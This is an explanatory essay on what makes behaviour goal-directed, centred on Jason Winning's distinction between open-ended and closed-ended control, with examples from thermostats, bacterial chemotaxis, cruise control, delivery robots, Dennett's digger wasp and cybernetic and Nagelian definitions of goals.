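# Open-ended and closed-ended controllers: what makes behaviour goal-directed and not merely deterministic

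## Controllers, goals and determinism

A controller is a part or system that steers a process by altering how it runs, without supplying most of its energy. A household thermostat, for example, opens and shuts a gas valve, and the burning gas heats the house. Cells, animals, aircraft and computers contain many controllers. Some only map a fixed set of inputs to a fixed set of outputs. Others, especially people, reliably pick whatever action suits a goal because it suits the goal. The philosopher Jason Winning, in *Open-Ended Control vs. Closed-Ended Control* (2021), called the first kind of control closed-ended and the second open-ended.

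The distinction between open-ended and closed-ended controllers bears on what makes behaviour goal-directed. A thermostat, a bacterium swimming towards food, a chess program and a person walking to a station may all be deterministic. The state of each, together with its surroundings and the laws of nature, may settle everything it does next. Yet people explain their behaviour in different ways. They would say that the walker set off early to catch the 8.15 train, and that the program moved its king because it was trying to avoid mate. Few would insist that the furnace came on because the thermostat was trying to keep the family warm. It seems enough to say that a drop in temperature closed a switch. If all four are equally deterministic, determinism cannot account for the difference.

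Specialists disagree about which systems are goal-directed. Tugby, in *Teleology* (2024), thinks thermostats and snake plants arguably are. Babcock and McShea, in *Agency as Internal Control* (2024), go further and count a rock falling down a well, though only as a minimal case. Bechtel and Bich (2021), in *Grounding cognition*, describe an enzyme as making a decision when a molecule binding at one site changes the reaction the enzyme catalyses at another. Winning denies that a bacterium could have any mechanism for considering what would be best for it. These views conflict only in part, because having a goal, making a decision and reasoning about what is best are different things.

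### What makes a cause a controller

Every controller is a cause, but most causes are not controllers. When a cue ball strikes another ball, it supplies the energy that moves the other ball. In 1964 Donald MacKay, a British physicist who wrote on cybernetics (the study of control and communication in machines and animals), used energy to distinguish control from this kind of causation, in a passage that Winning takes up. In a control system, MacKay wrote, the input determines the form of the output without supplying all of the output's energy. At least part of the input's energy goes into altering the structure through which the output's energy flows. When someone turns on a tap, for example, their hand turns the valve, and the pressure in the mains drives the water.

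The bacterium meets MacKay's criterion too. *Escherichia coli* swims by using rotary motors to turn five to ten long filaments called flagella. Bechtel and Bich call the flagellum a production mechanism, because it does the work of moving the cell, and they call the proteins that regulate it a control mechanism. When all the motors turn anticlockwise, the filaments form a single bundle and the cell runs straight ahead. When one or more turn clockwise, the bundle comes apart and the cell tumbles, then sets off again in a random direction. Once a small protein called CheY carries a phosphate group, it binds at a motor's base and switches the motor to clockwise, without supplying the power that turns it.

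Receptors near the cell's surface regulate how much CheY carries phosphate. They also adapt to the recent concentration of food, so they respond to changes in concentration and not just its level. While the concentration is rising, the cell runs for longer before it tumbles. This bias is enough to move the cell up the gradient on average.

Energy alone does not determine what counts as control, so Winning adds a second condition. There must be a systematic relationship between the condition that the controller detects and the effect it has on the process, which biologists call the input–output relation. A shout that triggers an avalanche supplies almost none of the avalanche's energy, but it does not control the avalanche, because different shouts do not produce correspondingly different avalanches. Without such conditions, whatever happened downstream of any event in a mechanism would count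 as control. The event responds to some condition, so it could be called a detection, and its effects carry information about that condition, so they could be called a signal.

### The thermostat

Negative feedback is one such systematic relationship. The controller measures the variable it acts on, compares the measurement with a reference value (the set-point), and acts to reduce the difference.

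Pearson's *An Overview and Brief History of Feedback Control*, the opening chapter of an engineering textbook by Franklin, Powell and Emami-Naeini, describes a thermostat heating a house on a cold morning. It is 50°F (10°C) outside, and at 6 a.m. the set-point rises from its overnight 55°F to 65°F (about 18°C). The room is now about ten degrees too cold, so the thermostat opens the gas valve and the furnace lights. Heat enters the house faster than it leaks out, and the temperature climbs until it is slightly above 65°F, when the thermostat shuts the valve. The house is well insulated, so the room cools slowly, and the furnace lights again when the temperature falls a little below 65°F.

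The small overshoot on each side is deliberate. The University of Exeter's *Types of Feedback Control* explains that designers of on-off controllers set the turn-on and turn-off temperatures slightly apart so that measurement noise does not keep flipping the switch. With a two-degree gap, for example, the device's whole behaviour is to turn the furnace on below 64°F, turn it off above 66°F, and leave it as it is in between.

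Those words do not mention comfort or family. One of the textbook's authors discovered the consequence at home, when builders put new ovens against the other side of the wall from his thermostat. On a cold day, with dinner in the oven, the thermostat warmed up, the furnace stayed off, and his study got very cold. The thermostat was not broken. It regulates the temperature at its sensor, which for most of the year happens to give people the temperature they want.

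A researcher may still call 65°F the thermostat's "goal". Winning does not object to the label, as long as the explanation does not depend on it. One can treat the pull towards the set-point as a plain causal disposition, like the tendency of a stretched spring to shorten. One can then explain how the room reaches 65°F without assuming that it *ought* to be at that temperature.

### Determinism and two kinds of explanation

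Determinism is the thesis that the complete state of the world at one time, with the laws of nature, fixes every later state. Carl Hoefer's *Causal Determinism*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives an example in which the state of the world in 1900 and the laws together entail that a man named Ted will fetch a beer from the fridge during a football game. Ted's thirst and the start of the game are not enough to entail that he gets up, because the telephone might ring first. Only a complete description of the world could entail that he does, and it would also entail everything else about the later world.

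Determinism is different from predictability, though people often confuse the two. In a chaotic system, tiny differences in the starting state grow into large ones, so a deterministic process can be impossible to forecast with finite measurements and computing power. Parts of an undetermined world could still be easy to forecast. Determinism also differs from fate. A fated event happens whatever anyone does, whereas under determinism a walker can catch a train because she set off early, and would have missed it if she had dawdled.

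Whether determinism is true remains open, and philosophers and physicists disagree about whether anyone could find out. The answer matters little to the puzzle about goals. The encyclopedia describes a world that is strictly deterministic except that once in a thousand years a particle appears from nothing. Determinism would be false in that world, but all the worries it raises about human action would remain. Programmers also call a program deterministic if the same internal state and the same input always yield the same output. A chess program can be deterministic in this local sense whatever physicists conclude about the universe.

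A mechanistic explanation accounts for what a system does by its parts, what they do and how they are organised, without appeal to goals or norms. For example, a bacterium tumbled because phosphorylated CheY bound to a motor, the motor reversed, and the bundle of filaments separated. Such an explanation may refer only to states that occur while the behaviour is under way, so it cannot use the end result to explain how that result came about. It must also replace words such as "enough", "too many" and "appropriate" with quantities and causes.

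A teleological explanation accounts for behaviour by the goal it serves. Tugby's example is that bees huddle together for the sake of keeping warm. Such explanations refer to an outcome that the behaviour tends to bring about, and critics have long objected that a future event would then have to cause a present one. Tugby answers that the outcome need never happen. A knife has the function of cutting even if it stays in its drawer for ever, and a cut that never happens cannot cause anything. On his account, statements about functions are at least partly about what a thing can do now.

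Mechanistic and teleological explanations can apply to the same system. Winning gives the example of a tug-of-war. Every person on the rope has intentions, yet one can explain mechanistically why one team won by adding up the forces on the rope and leaving the intentions out. So an explanation is teleological only if it uses goals to explain the outcome, even when the system has goals. The philosopher Ernest Nagel held that talk of goals in science reduces, in principle, to talk of mechanisms, whereas Tugby holds that some goal-directedness is a real feature of the world that no such reduction captures.

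One way to compare explanations is by the counterfactuals they support. A counterfactual is a statement of what would have happened had something been different, for example "had someone left the window open, the furnace would have run for longer". Such statements can be true of a deterministic device, because they concern what it would do from a different starting point, and determinism only means that each starting point leads to one course of events. An explanation that lists parts and causes may support different counterfactuals from one that cites a goal, even when both fit everything that actually happened.

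### Feedback, novelty and chance

The terms "open-ended" and "closed-ended" resemble the older engineering terms "open-loop" and "closed-loop", which have a different meaning: they describe whether a controller uses feedback. A closed-loop controller measures the output it controls and uses the measurement to compute its next action, while an open-loop controller does not. One open-loop example, from a list by Toronto Metropolitan University, is a toaster, which heats according to its setting regardless of the state of the bread.

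A car's cruise control shows how little this has to do with open-endedness. In the simplified model of the Pearson textbook, each degree of throttle adds 10 mph to the car's speed, and each one per cent of uphill grade takes off 5 mph. Let r be the speed that the driver asks for, y the actual speed and w the grade in per cent. The open-loop controller ignores the speedometer and sets the throttle to r/10 degrees, which gives

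y = r − 5w

At a requested 65 mph the car does exactly 65 on the flat and 60 on a one per cent hill. The closed-loop controller reads the speedometer and sets the throttle to 10(r − y), which gives

y = (100r − 5w)/101

Now the car does about 64.4 mph on the flat, slightly under what the driver asked for, and about 64.3 mph on the hill. Feedback has cut the effect of the hill by a factor of 101, from 5 mph to about 0.05 mph.

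That is a large practical gain, but it doesn't change the kind of control. Each controller follows one line of arithmetic that specifies its output for every input, so each is "closed-ended" in Winning's sense. The thermostat is closed-loop because it measures the room, but it is also closed-ended because its rule is complete. Control can also be open-loop and open-ended. A woman who writes a will chooses its provisions to suit what she wants for her children, but she will never be able to measure the result. Her control over her estate is therefore open-loop, even though she is clearly choosing means for their fitness to an end.

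"Open-endedness" is also a term in machine learning and in artificial life, the field that builds lifelike systems in software and other media, where it means the continual production of novelty. *TerraLingua* (2026), a study of language-model agents that share a simulated world, describes open-ended evolution as producing novel and increasingly complex outcomes without settling into equilibrium. *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* (2024), by Hughes and colleagues, defines a system as open-ended for a given observer if the sequence of things it produces is both novel and learnable. "Learnable" means that seeing more of the history makes the products easier to predict. *Characterizing Open-Ended Evolution Through Undecidability Mechanisms in Random Boolean Networks* (2025) reports no full consensus on a definition, and *An Information-Theoretic Definition for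 Open-Ended Learning* (2026) still finds no rigorous one.

None of these definitions depends on whether anything selects a means because it suits a goal. *TerraLingua* presents its agents' development as open-ended partly because that development has no objective specified in advance. Conversely, an open-ended controller in Winning's sense may produce nothing new. For example, a man might take the same road to work for thirty years and create nothing new by doing so, even though he would have taken another road if the bridge had been closed.

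Babcock and McShea, following the philosopher Daniel Dennett, argue that behaviour can have a goal even if prior causes determine it, because determining an outcome is not the same as controlling it. In a deterministic world, the movements of a person who throws a pair of dice determine how the dice land, but the thrower has no control over the numbers. Someone who could make the dice land as she chose would have that control, even if her deliberations were just as deterministic as the ordinary thrower's. Babcock and McShea use "control" in a broad sense, on which A controls B if changes in A reliably show up as changes in B. This definition keeps the systematic relationship that Winning requires but drops MacKay's condition about energy. The dice example supports the distinction with or without that condition.

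Randomness does not make behaviour goal-directed either. A radioactive atom may decay at a moment that nothing determines, but it has no goal. Winning allows that a controller with partly random outputs can still be closed-ended, so long as the probabilities do not depend on what would be good or appropriate. For example, a thermostat might light the furnace nine times out of ten when the room falls below 64°F, and otherwise wait a minute and try again. If the randomness were genuine, the thermostat would be indeterministic but still closed-ended.

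## The distinction between closed-ended and open-ended control

Winning drew the distinction to answer a question about biology. Biologists use mechanisms to explain what cells do, and they describe some parts of these mechanisms as controlling others. But people often define control in terms of goals. A physiology textbook he quotes, for example, defines a control system as components "that can be made to achieve a desired response". If control always involves somebody's desires, explanations that mention it might not be mechanistic.

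Biologists cannot leave control out of their explanations, because an organism has to build and repair itself while its surroundings change, and it regulates that work from within. An electric fan needs no internal control because people switch it on and repair it. Winning therefore asked which kind of control a mechanistic explanation can include, and concluded that it can include only closed-ended control.

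### The definitions

Control is closed-ended when it has what Winning calls a "fully specified input–output relation". The possible inputs form a closed set, and so do the possible outputs. A rule takes each input to an output, and someone could write the whole rule down. If I is the set of inputs and O the set of outputs, the rule is a function

f: I → O

Anyone who knows f and the current input can predict what the controller will do without knowing what the control is for. For the thermostat with a two-degree gap, I is the three temperature bands and O is the three responses.

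Open-ended control is a capacity to influence a process in a way that "tracks appropriateness across an open-ended range of kinds of circumstances". Winning adds that such control "defies characterization" by a well-defined input–output relation. People usually mean open-ended control when they ask whether someone is in control of something. A nurse in control of a ward can deal with a burst pipe or a missing patient, and nobody could have given her a complete list of such events with a response to each.

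"Appropriate" here means appropriate to a goal, and the controller has to select the means *because* it is appropriate. This excludes lucky matches. A man who carries an umbrella every day has the right equipment whenever it rains, but the rain has nothing to do with it. His neighbour looks at the sky first and decides what to take. On a wet day they both carry umbrellas, and only the neighbour does so because it suits the weather. (In his introduction Winning writes of the appropriateness of the process that the controller acts on. In his conclusion he writes of the means, which fits the rest of his argument better.)

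It can be hard to tell whether a behaviour is under open-ended or closed-ended control. Craver, in *When mechanistic models explain*, describes experiments in which Daniel Povinelli gave chimpanzees a stick and a clear tube with a peanut inside and a trap in its floor. Three of seven chimpanzees learned to push the peanut out without losing it. They apparently did so by following a rule, to insert the stick at the end furthest from the peanut, and not by understanding the trap. When Povinelli turned the tube over, so that the trap was on top and could catch nothing, they kept following the rule. Doing so did not put them at a disadvantage, so the result is only suggestive.

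Winning describes open-ended control as a rudimentary form of instrumental rationality, the ability to choose means that serve one's ends. He requires only that it be reliable "within some bounds" and says it need not involve cognition or mental representations.

### Two delivery robots

Suppose two robots carry medicines from a hospital pharmacy to a ward. They can take a 40-metre corridor through door A, a 60-metre corridor through door B, or a 150-metre doorless path around the outside of the building. Each door may be open or shut, and sensors send the state of both doors to both robots.

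The first robot's programmer worked out the best route for each of the four cases and stored the routes. Before each trip, the second robot searches a map for the shortest route on which every door is open. As long as the building stays the same, the robots make identical trips, so nobody could tell them apart by watching where they go.

The hospital then installs a third door, C, in the short corridor behind door A. Technicians add it to the map and connect its sensor. The table compares the robots' routes before the change with their routes on days when door C is shut.

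| Door A | Door B | Both robots, before door C | Stored routes, door C shut | Map search, door C shut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open | Open | Through A, 40 m | Stops at door C | Through B, 60 m |
| Open | Shut | Through A, 40 m | Stops at door C | Outside, 150 m |
| Shut | Open | Through B, 60 m | Through B, 60 m | Through B, 60 m |
| Shut | Shut | Outside, 150 m | Outside, 150 m | Outside, 150 m |

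With three doors there are eight cases, and the first robot still handles six of them correctly, including the four in which door C is open. Its programmer could fix the other two by storing eight routes instead of four. But the number of cases doubles with every door, so a building with twenty doors would need 1,048,576 routes. If the ward moves to the other end of the building, the programmer has to replace every route stored in the first robot, but only has to give the second robot a new destination.

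Russell and Norvig (1995) make the same comparison with an automated taxi in their textbook *Artificial Intelligence*. A "reflex" taxi brakes when the brake lights of the car in front come on, because its designer worked out beforehand that braking is correct in that case. A "goal-based" taxi predicts that the car in front will slow down and finds that only braking will avoid a collision. When it rains, the goal-based taxi can update its stored information about its brakes, and all the relevant behaviour changes accordingly, whereas someone would have to rewrite many of the reflex taxi's rules. Russell and Norvig also calculate that a complete lookup table for chess would have about 35^100 entries, so listing every case is often impractical.

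The first delivery robot's control is clearly closed-ended. The second robot is a much better candidate for open-ended control. Across many changes of door, corridor and destination, it takes the route that suits the delivery, and its search selects that route because it suits the delivery. However, an unmapped obstacle, such as a cleaner's bucket, would stop it just as door C stopped the first robot. One could also object that its program has a fixed input–output relation too, because it assigns a route to every combination of map, door states and destination. No one could have told the robots apart by observing them only in the four original situations.

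### Why mechanistic explanations need closed-ended control

Winning's argument has two premises:

1. A mechanistic explanation may not depend on unreduced goals, norms or reasons.
2. An explanation that relies on open-ended control depends on a norm, because the appropriateness of the action does the explaining.

It follows that a purely mechanistic explanation cannot rely on open-ended control, so any control it relies on must be closed-ended.

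For the first premise, Winning draws on Craver's 2014 list of things other than causes and mechanisms that an explanation might cite, including attractors, final causes, laws, norms, reasons, statistical relations and symmetries. Winning counts an explanation that relies on anything in the list as at best a hybrid. This criterion is stricter than he needs, because his argument depends only on excluding final causes, norms and reasons. Someone could accept the argument and still think that laws and symmetries belong in mechanistic explanations.

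The word "unreduced" means that a mechanistic explanation can still appeal to guidance by goals if it includes "mechanistic details explaining how such guidance comes about". Winning's argument therefore doesn't rule out a mechanism with open-ended control, but a researcher who wants a mechanistic explanation can't assume that capacity without explaining it.

The second premise follows from the definition. We explain an action by open-ended control when we say that the controller did it because it was appropriate, and by closed-ended control when we say that earlier events and the controller's rule were sufficient for it. For example, the first delivery robot took corridor B because its sensor readings indicated that A was shut and B was open, and the stored route for that case was B. This explanation does not depend on B being a good way to the ward, since the same kind of explanation would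 account for the mistake if the programmer had stored a bad route.

Winning's first example is deliberately absurd. Fumarase is an enzyme that reacts with fumaric acid during respiration, the process by which cells get energy from food. He imagines explaining its role by claiming that it "does whatever is the best thing within its power to facilitate respiration". On this view, fumarase would react with some other molecule instead if that helped respiration more. The problem is that "best" names a norm, not a chemical operation.

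Rewording the claim does not help. Saying that fumarase helps to secure the goal of respiration removes the word "best", but it explains the process by its end result, which a mechanistic explanation must not do. Another option is to say that, at the time it acts, fumarase is able to do whatever secures the goal. This avoids having a later event cause an earlier one, but it attributes something like practical wisdom to a single enzyme, and nobody has explained how a molecule could have that.

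Under Weber's law, the sensitivity of a sense varies roughly inversely with the background level. Human eyes follow this pattern, which helps them work in both starlight and bright sun, even though the background light differs by ten orders of magnitude. Bacteria that swim towards food follow it too, so a rise in concentration from 10 to 11 units has about the same effect on them as a rise from 100 to 110.

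Winning imagines two laboratories that study this in *E. coli*. Researchers at lab X find a group of interacting proteins that seems to adjust the bacterium's sensitivity, but they can't work out how, so they add it to their model as a "Weber's Law module". Researchers at lab Y object that this isn't illuminating. The researchers at lab X reply that Weber's law is an evolutionary optimum, so they can predict what the module will do by asking what would be best for the bacterium.

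Winning rejects that reply, but he thinks lab X can keep the module. The lab's researchers could say either that the module "optimizes" the bacterium's sensitivity or that it adjusts the sensitivity in a way that tends to fit Weber's law. The proteins and the data are the same either way, but "optimizes" is a teleological description, while the Weber's law description is of a causal disposition. If the researchers choose the causal description, it is an accidental feature of the module that its adjustments come close to what is best for the bacterium.

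Winning uses "accidental", an odd word for something that natural selection may well have favoured, to describe what the module itself does, not why bacteria have one. He accepts that biologists can reason validly from what would be optimal, and says only that the explanations they reach this way are teleological.

A change in the environment could distinguish the two descriptions. If the bacteria were moved to a medium where they would find more food with a different pattern of sensitivity, a module that literally "optimizes" should switch to that pattern, while one that only has a disposition to follow Weber's law should carry on as before. The causal description is still useful because it identifies which proteins make the adjustment and at what point in the sequence, so researchers can predict what will happen if they interfere with those proteins.

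A mechanistic explanation can still include things that have goals, such as the people in Winning's tug-of-war, as long as it leaves their aims out. Their aims are relevant to other questions. If someone asks why a team moved its heaviest member to the end of the rope, the natural answer is that they thought it would help them win.

Researchers can also use normative words loosely, as with the thermostat's "goal". They can ask how a cell generates the signal that it "should" divide and answer with a series of chemical reactions. William Bechtel describes control mechanisms as altering other mechanisms so that they "produce phenomena appropriate to the circumstances". By Winning's standard, this summary is harmless unless the appropriateness of the phenomena is meant to explain why they occurred.

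### Tropistic behaviour and responsiveness to reasons

Winning also says that the operations in a mechanistic explanation must be "tropistic". A tropism is an automatic response to a stimulus, such as a plant's growth towards light. Winning calls behaviour tropistic if one can explain it without asking whether it was appropriate to a goal. The term comes from Daniel Dennett's essay *Mechanism and Responsibility* (1973), reprinted in his collection *Brainstorms* (1981).

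Dennett's illustration was a digger wasp of the genus *Sphex*. The wasp paralyses a cricket as food for her young and leaves it at the entrance to her burrow. She goes inside to inspect, comes out and drags the cricket in. If an experimenter moves the cricket a few inches away during the inspection, she drags it back to the entrance and goes in to inspect again. According to the story, one wasp did this forty times.

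Dennett then imagined designers who improve the wasp. Whenever they think of a circumstance that would defeat her, they add a routine for it. Eventually nobody would call her behaviour rigid, but there would always be a circumstance the designers had not thought of, and her control system would be the same kind of thing as before, only more complex. Designers can guarantee appropriate responses only to a limited number of inputs whose significance stays within known limits. Dennett concluded that, in this extended sense, "any behavior controlled by a finite mechanism must be tropistic", including human behaviour.

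The wasp is a poor example. Keijzer (2013), in *The Sphex story*, traced the anecdote to the French naturalist Henri Fabre, who reported in 1879 that he had moved one wasp's cricket forty times. But when Fabre repeated the experiment in another colony, one wasp dragged the cricket straight in after two or three trials, and her neighbours eventually did the same. Later observers also got mixed results. A popular science book of 1931 mentioned an American wasp that stopped repeating herself, but the engineer Dean Wooldridge left her out when he retold the story in 1963, and philosophers took the story from him. Dennett's argument does not need the anecdote, since his imaginary designers would fail to foresee some situations however clever real wasps are.

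Dennett was answering the philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre, who called behaviour rational if and only if some logically relevant consideration could influence it, and who argued that physiology could never show such behaviour to have sufficient causes. In *Tropism and Equivocation*, Strander reconstructs the reasoning that Dennett attributed to MacIntyre as follows. Any system with a mechanistic explanation is tropistic, so some relevant considerations do not affect it. Such a system is not rational, and if a system is not rational, its beliefs and desires can't explain what it does. Dennett did not conclude that people are irrational.

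Dennett argued that a system can miss some considerations and still be rational, because rationality comes in degrees. Strander adds that the opposing argument conflicts with MacIntyre's own definition, which requires sensitivity to *some* relevant consideration, not to all of them.

The definition of open-ended control could have the same ambiguity. If it required acting appropriately in every possible circumstance, no finite system would have open-ended control. Winning avoids this with the phrase "within some bounds", so the nurse can be in control of her ward even though there are some emergencies she could not handle.

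Dennett also argues that mechanistic explanations and explanations by reasons need not be rivals. When someone enters 18 × 6 into a working desk calculator, its circuits make it display 108, and that answer is still correct. Similarly, a mechanistic explanation of a person's action leaves open whether the action was sensible.

Winning compares open-ended control with what philosophers of action call reasons-responsiveness. Roughly, a person's action is reasons-responsive if it comes from an ability to recognise reasons and act on them, so that she would have acted differently given a good enough reason. The woman who sets off early for the 8.15 would turn round if a neighbour told her no trains were running. MacIntyre's test of rational behaviour is similar.

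It matters how the reason has its effect. In one of Dennett's examples, someone creeps up behind a man and yells "Flinch, please!" in his ear. The man flinches, as requested, but he isn't complying with the request. The noise made him flinch, so he didn't need to understand the words, and "Stay still!" would presumably have worked as well.

Winning says that open-ended control does not require cognition, but he does not explain how a component without cognition could select a means because it is appropriate. This weakens the comparison with people. They can recognise reasons, so it is fairly clear how they could do something because it is appropriate.

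### Chance and norms

In a footnote, Winning allows for controllers that are partly random, such as a thermostat that lights the furnace nine times out of ten. For these controllers, the function f gives the probability of each output for a given input. They are closed-ended as long as "non-normative factors" fix those probabilities.

Open-ended control can involve chance. A footballer who always aims her penalties to the left will soon find goalkeepers diving that way. Suppose she instead mixes her shots at random and chooses the odds to suit each goalkeeper. No one can predict her next shot, perhaps not even the footballer, but her control is still open-ended because she picked the odds that give her the best chance of scoring.

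Strander, following the philosopher Gary Watson, also argues that a successful mechanistic science might be full of irreducible probabilities. If mechanistic explanations threaten explanations by purposes at all, such a science would threaten them just as much as a deterministic one would.

The other footnote concerns norms. Some philosophers might argue that a regular input–output relation is enough for a system to embody a norm. A thermostat that has always lit the furnace below 64°F does seem to go wrong when it fails to. Winning doesn't say whether he agrees, but replies that such a norm, even if it exists, could contribute nothing to a purely mechanistic explanation. If dirt on an electrical contact kept the furnace off, the dirt explains why the room is cold. Adding that the furnace ought to have come on doesn't further explain how the room got cold.

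### Whether "control" is only a placeholder

Someone might object to any mention of control in a mechanistic explanation, even closed-ended control. A controller is made of parts, and once biologists know what those parts do, they can explain everything by the parts, so mentioning the controller as well is redundant. Until then, the word "control" may just cover a gap in their knowledge.

Craver uses "filler terms" for words, such as "activate", "inhibit" and "encode", that stand in for an explanation of how something works. He considers them harmless when people use them to mark work still to be done, or when scientists could replace them with something they already understand, as with "coding" in DNA. They hinder progress when people forget that the terms are provisional and wrongly believe they have understood the process.

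Winning replies, following the philosopher Stuart Glennan, that an explanation can be complete at one level. A biologist can explain how a bacterium finds food in terms of its receptors, signalling proteins and motors, without explaining each protein in terms of its atoms. Craver would agree at least that more detail is not always better. He thinks an ideally complete description of a mechanism would be useless to human beings because they could not keep track of it all.

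Craver's work also raises a harder objection. He distinguishes explaining a system from merely modelling its behaviour, and thinks a model can reproduce a system's inputs and outputs accurately without explaining anything. Ptolemy's astronomy predicted where the planets would appear but did not explain why they move. In 1952 Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley published a mathematical model of the electrical impulse in a squid's nerve fibre. It worked very well, but they insisted it was not an explanation. A fully specified input–output relation looks like another model that predicts behaviour without explaining it.

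The objection is right about the controller's own behaviour. Saying that the module in *E. coli* follows Weber's law does not explain why it does. But the module can still help to explain how the whole bacterium swims, just as a mechanic can explain a car's steering by its power-steering pump without taking the pump apart. *Winning* claims no more than that. Lab X's appeal to what is best for the bacterium is harder to defend, because it would sound like an explanation while hiding the fact that the researchers don't know the mechanism.

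### Whether the distinction applies to explanations or to systems

The terms "open-ended" and "closed-ended" could describe controllers or ways of explaining what controllers do. Winning's stated conclusion is about explanations: those that rely on control can count as mechanistic only if the control is closed-ended. He introduces his definitions as two ways in which a mechanistic explanation can invoke control. In his footnote about chance, the distinction depends on whether someone *treats* the probabilities as fixed by non-normative factors. The Weber's-law module is a single group of proteins described in two ways. A reader might conclude that no controller is open-ended in itself, and that the distinction only classifies ways of talking about controllers.

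Winning defines open-ended control as a capacity of the controller, and he describes an open-ended controller as one that "does not operate with a fixed input–output relation". He writes that treating a component as capable of open-ended control means saying that "the component, itself" has a reliability beyond causal regularity. This is false of fumarase, which would not switch to a more helpful molecule if there were one, and he thinks it is also false of the bacterium.

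So the distinction applies primarily to explanations, but it has consequences for systems, because whether an explanation by open-ended control is true depends on what the system can do. Winning's argument concerns only whether an explanation is mechanistic, which depends on what does the explaining in it. The argument would be just as sound if nothing had open-ended control.

He gives no test in the paper for deciding which systems have it, although Winning (2019), in *The Mechanistic and Normative Structure of Agency*, had already proposed that being an agent depends on having a certain kind of perspective. The delivery robots show why a test would be useful. A hospital porter might say that either robot went through door B because that was the best open way to the ward. For the robot with stored routes, this explanation really describes its programmer, who chose B for that reason when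 he filled in the table. The porter would discover this the first time someone shut door C. For the robot with the map, the explanation might be literally true.

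## Persistence and plasticity as marks of goal-directed behaviour

From the 1940s onwards, several scientists and philosophers tried to define goal-directedness by observable behaviour, without asking what a system wants or intends. They came to rely on two marks, persistence and plasticity. A system shows persistence if it reaches a goal by holding its course despite disturbances. It shows plasticity if it reaches the same goal by a different course when circumstances change. Tugby (2024), in *The property of goal-directedness*, gives the example of a falcon hunting over a grassy field. Wherever the falcon starts, it heads for its prey and adjusts its flight if the prey moves or something gets in the way.

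If persistence and plasticity were enough to make behaviour goal-directed, an experimenter could discover a system's goal by disturbing the system and watching where it ended up. She would not need to know how the system worked, and the same definition would apply to falcons, kidneys and missiles.

### Purpose as negative feedback

During the Second World War, the mathematician Norbert Wiener and the engineer Julian Bigelow tried to build a device that would predict where an enemy aircraft would be by the time a shell reached it. According to *The Birth of Cybernetics*, the project was not a success, but it led Wiener to think of purposeful behaviour as reducing the gap between the present state of affairs and an intended one. Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow (1943), in *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology*, turned this idea into a classification of behaviour:

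- Behaviour is *active* if the object itself is the source of the energy in its output. It is *passive* if the energy comes from the immediate input, as when someone throws a stone.
- Active behaviour is *purposeful* if one can interpret it as directed to a goal, meaning a final condition in which the object reaches a definite correlation in time or space with something else.
- Purposeful behaviour is *teleological* if negative feedback controls it, so that the remaining distance from the goal alters what the object does along the way.

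A clock is orderly but not purposeful, because its hands do not move towards any final condition. A torpedo that seeks its target is purposeful and also teleological, because signals from the target correct its course. A frog striking at a fly is purposeful but not teleological, because the strike is probably too fast for signals from the fly to correct it. Rosenblueth and colleagues also distinguished predictive from non-predictive behaviour. An amoeba follows whatever attracts it, while a cat runs towards where the mouse is going to be.

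Teleology defined this way is compatible with determinism. The classification's weak point is the phrase "may be interpreted" in the definition of purpose, which Rosenblueth and colleagues admitted was vague. Later writers tried to replace it with something more exact.

### Goals as outcomes reached under many conditions

Gerd Sommerhoff, in *Analytical Biology* (1950), defined a relation that he called directive correlation. Suppose an automatic gun is tracking an aircraft. The aircraft's earlier position, C, affects both where the aircraft is when the gun fires, E, and where the gun is pointing, R. The outcome, G, is a hit. R is directively correlated with E, with respect to G, if:

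1. varying C within some range would vary both R and E;
2. every matching pair of R and E that results would lead to G; and
3. mismatched pairs, such as the aim for one flight path combined with a different flight path, would not lead to G.

The last condition excludes outcomes that would have happened anyway. If a shell destroyed the aircraft wherever the gun pointed, the hit would not be evidence that the gun was aimed.

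The philosopher R. B. Braithwaite instead considered the range of conditions under which a system succeeds. In *Scientific Explanation* (1953), he let a system's initial state e and a set of conditions in its surroundings f together determine a chain of events. If Γ is the goal, the "variancy" of the behaviour is the collection

V = {f : the chain that e and f determine ends in Γ}

The behaviour is plastic if V has more than one member. For the two delivery robots, each f is a combination of open and shut doors, and there are eight combinations once the hospital has installed door C. V has eight members for the robot that searches a map and six for the robot with stored routes. Both robots are therefore plastic by Braithwaite's definition, and the stored-route robot, which is clearly closed-ended, is only slightly less plastic than the other.

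Nagel's definition, as Tugby sets it out, starts with a system that is already in its goal state, G, and has parts whose states can vary. A "primary variation" is a change in one part that would take the system out of G if the other parts stayed as they were. The system is directively organised towards G if, when a primary variation occurs within some range, the other parts change so that the system stays in G or returns to it. The wider the range, the more directively organised the system is.

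Nagel's main example was the water content of a mammal's blood, which stays at about 90 per cent. If the animal drinks a lot, its kidneys remove water faster and its muscles change how much water they release, until the concentration is back to normal. If the kidneys carried on at the same rate, the blood would become too dilute.

Nagel also required the controlling variables to be independent, or "orthogonal". Within limits, any value of one variable must be compatible with any values of the others at the same moment. His example was the Watt governor, a pair of spinning weighted arms that regulate a steam engine. When the engine speeds up, the arms spread and reduce the supply of steam. If someone disconnects the governor, any engine speed can occur with any spread of the arms, so the two depend on each other only because an engineer connected them.

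The biologist Ernst Mayr instead defined a process as goal-directed if an evolved program guides it to an endpoint. Nagel objected that this definition would include the knee-jerk reflex. He also argued that people cannot observe the program, so their judgements about goals must rest on something else. Okasha (2022), in *Goal Attributions in Biology*, replies that Nagel's last argument relies on confusing what makes a process goal-directed with how people find out that it is. The reply applies to every definition in terms of behaviour, because persistence and plasticity might be good evidence of a goal without being what makes a process goal-directed.

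### The marble and the pendulum

A marble flicked up the side of a bowl rolls back and eventually settles at the bottom, whatever the direction or strength of the push, as long as it stays inside the bowl. By the definitions of persistence and plasticity, the marble seems to have the goal of being at the bottom. A pendulum that comes to rest again after a gust of wind and many other stable physical systems seem to have goals too. *Reflections on Ernest Nagel's 1977 Dewey Lectures* notes that stability results in mechanics resemble arguments about persistence in biology.

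Nagel hoped to exclude these cases by requiring independence, because the laws of motion make the restoring force on the marble depend on its displacement. But Bedau, in *Goal-directed systems and the good*, points out that Nagel did not make clear which variables must be independent. Bedau tries six versions of the requirement and finds a counterexample to each.

| Requirement | Counterexample |
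|---|---|
| At least two independent variables govern the system | A pendulum on a rubber band whose length changes with the temperature meets it |
| There are at least two independent restoring forces | A pendulum with a steel bob above a magnet meets it |
| The independent restoring forces are also coordinated | The kidneys and muscles fail it, because each responds only to the water in the blood |
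| The disturbing forces are independent of the restoring forces | Working goal-directed systems fail it, because they keep the two in balance |
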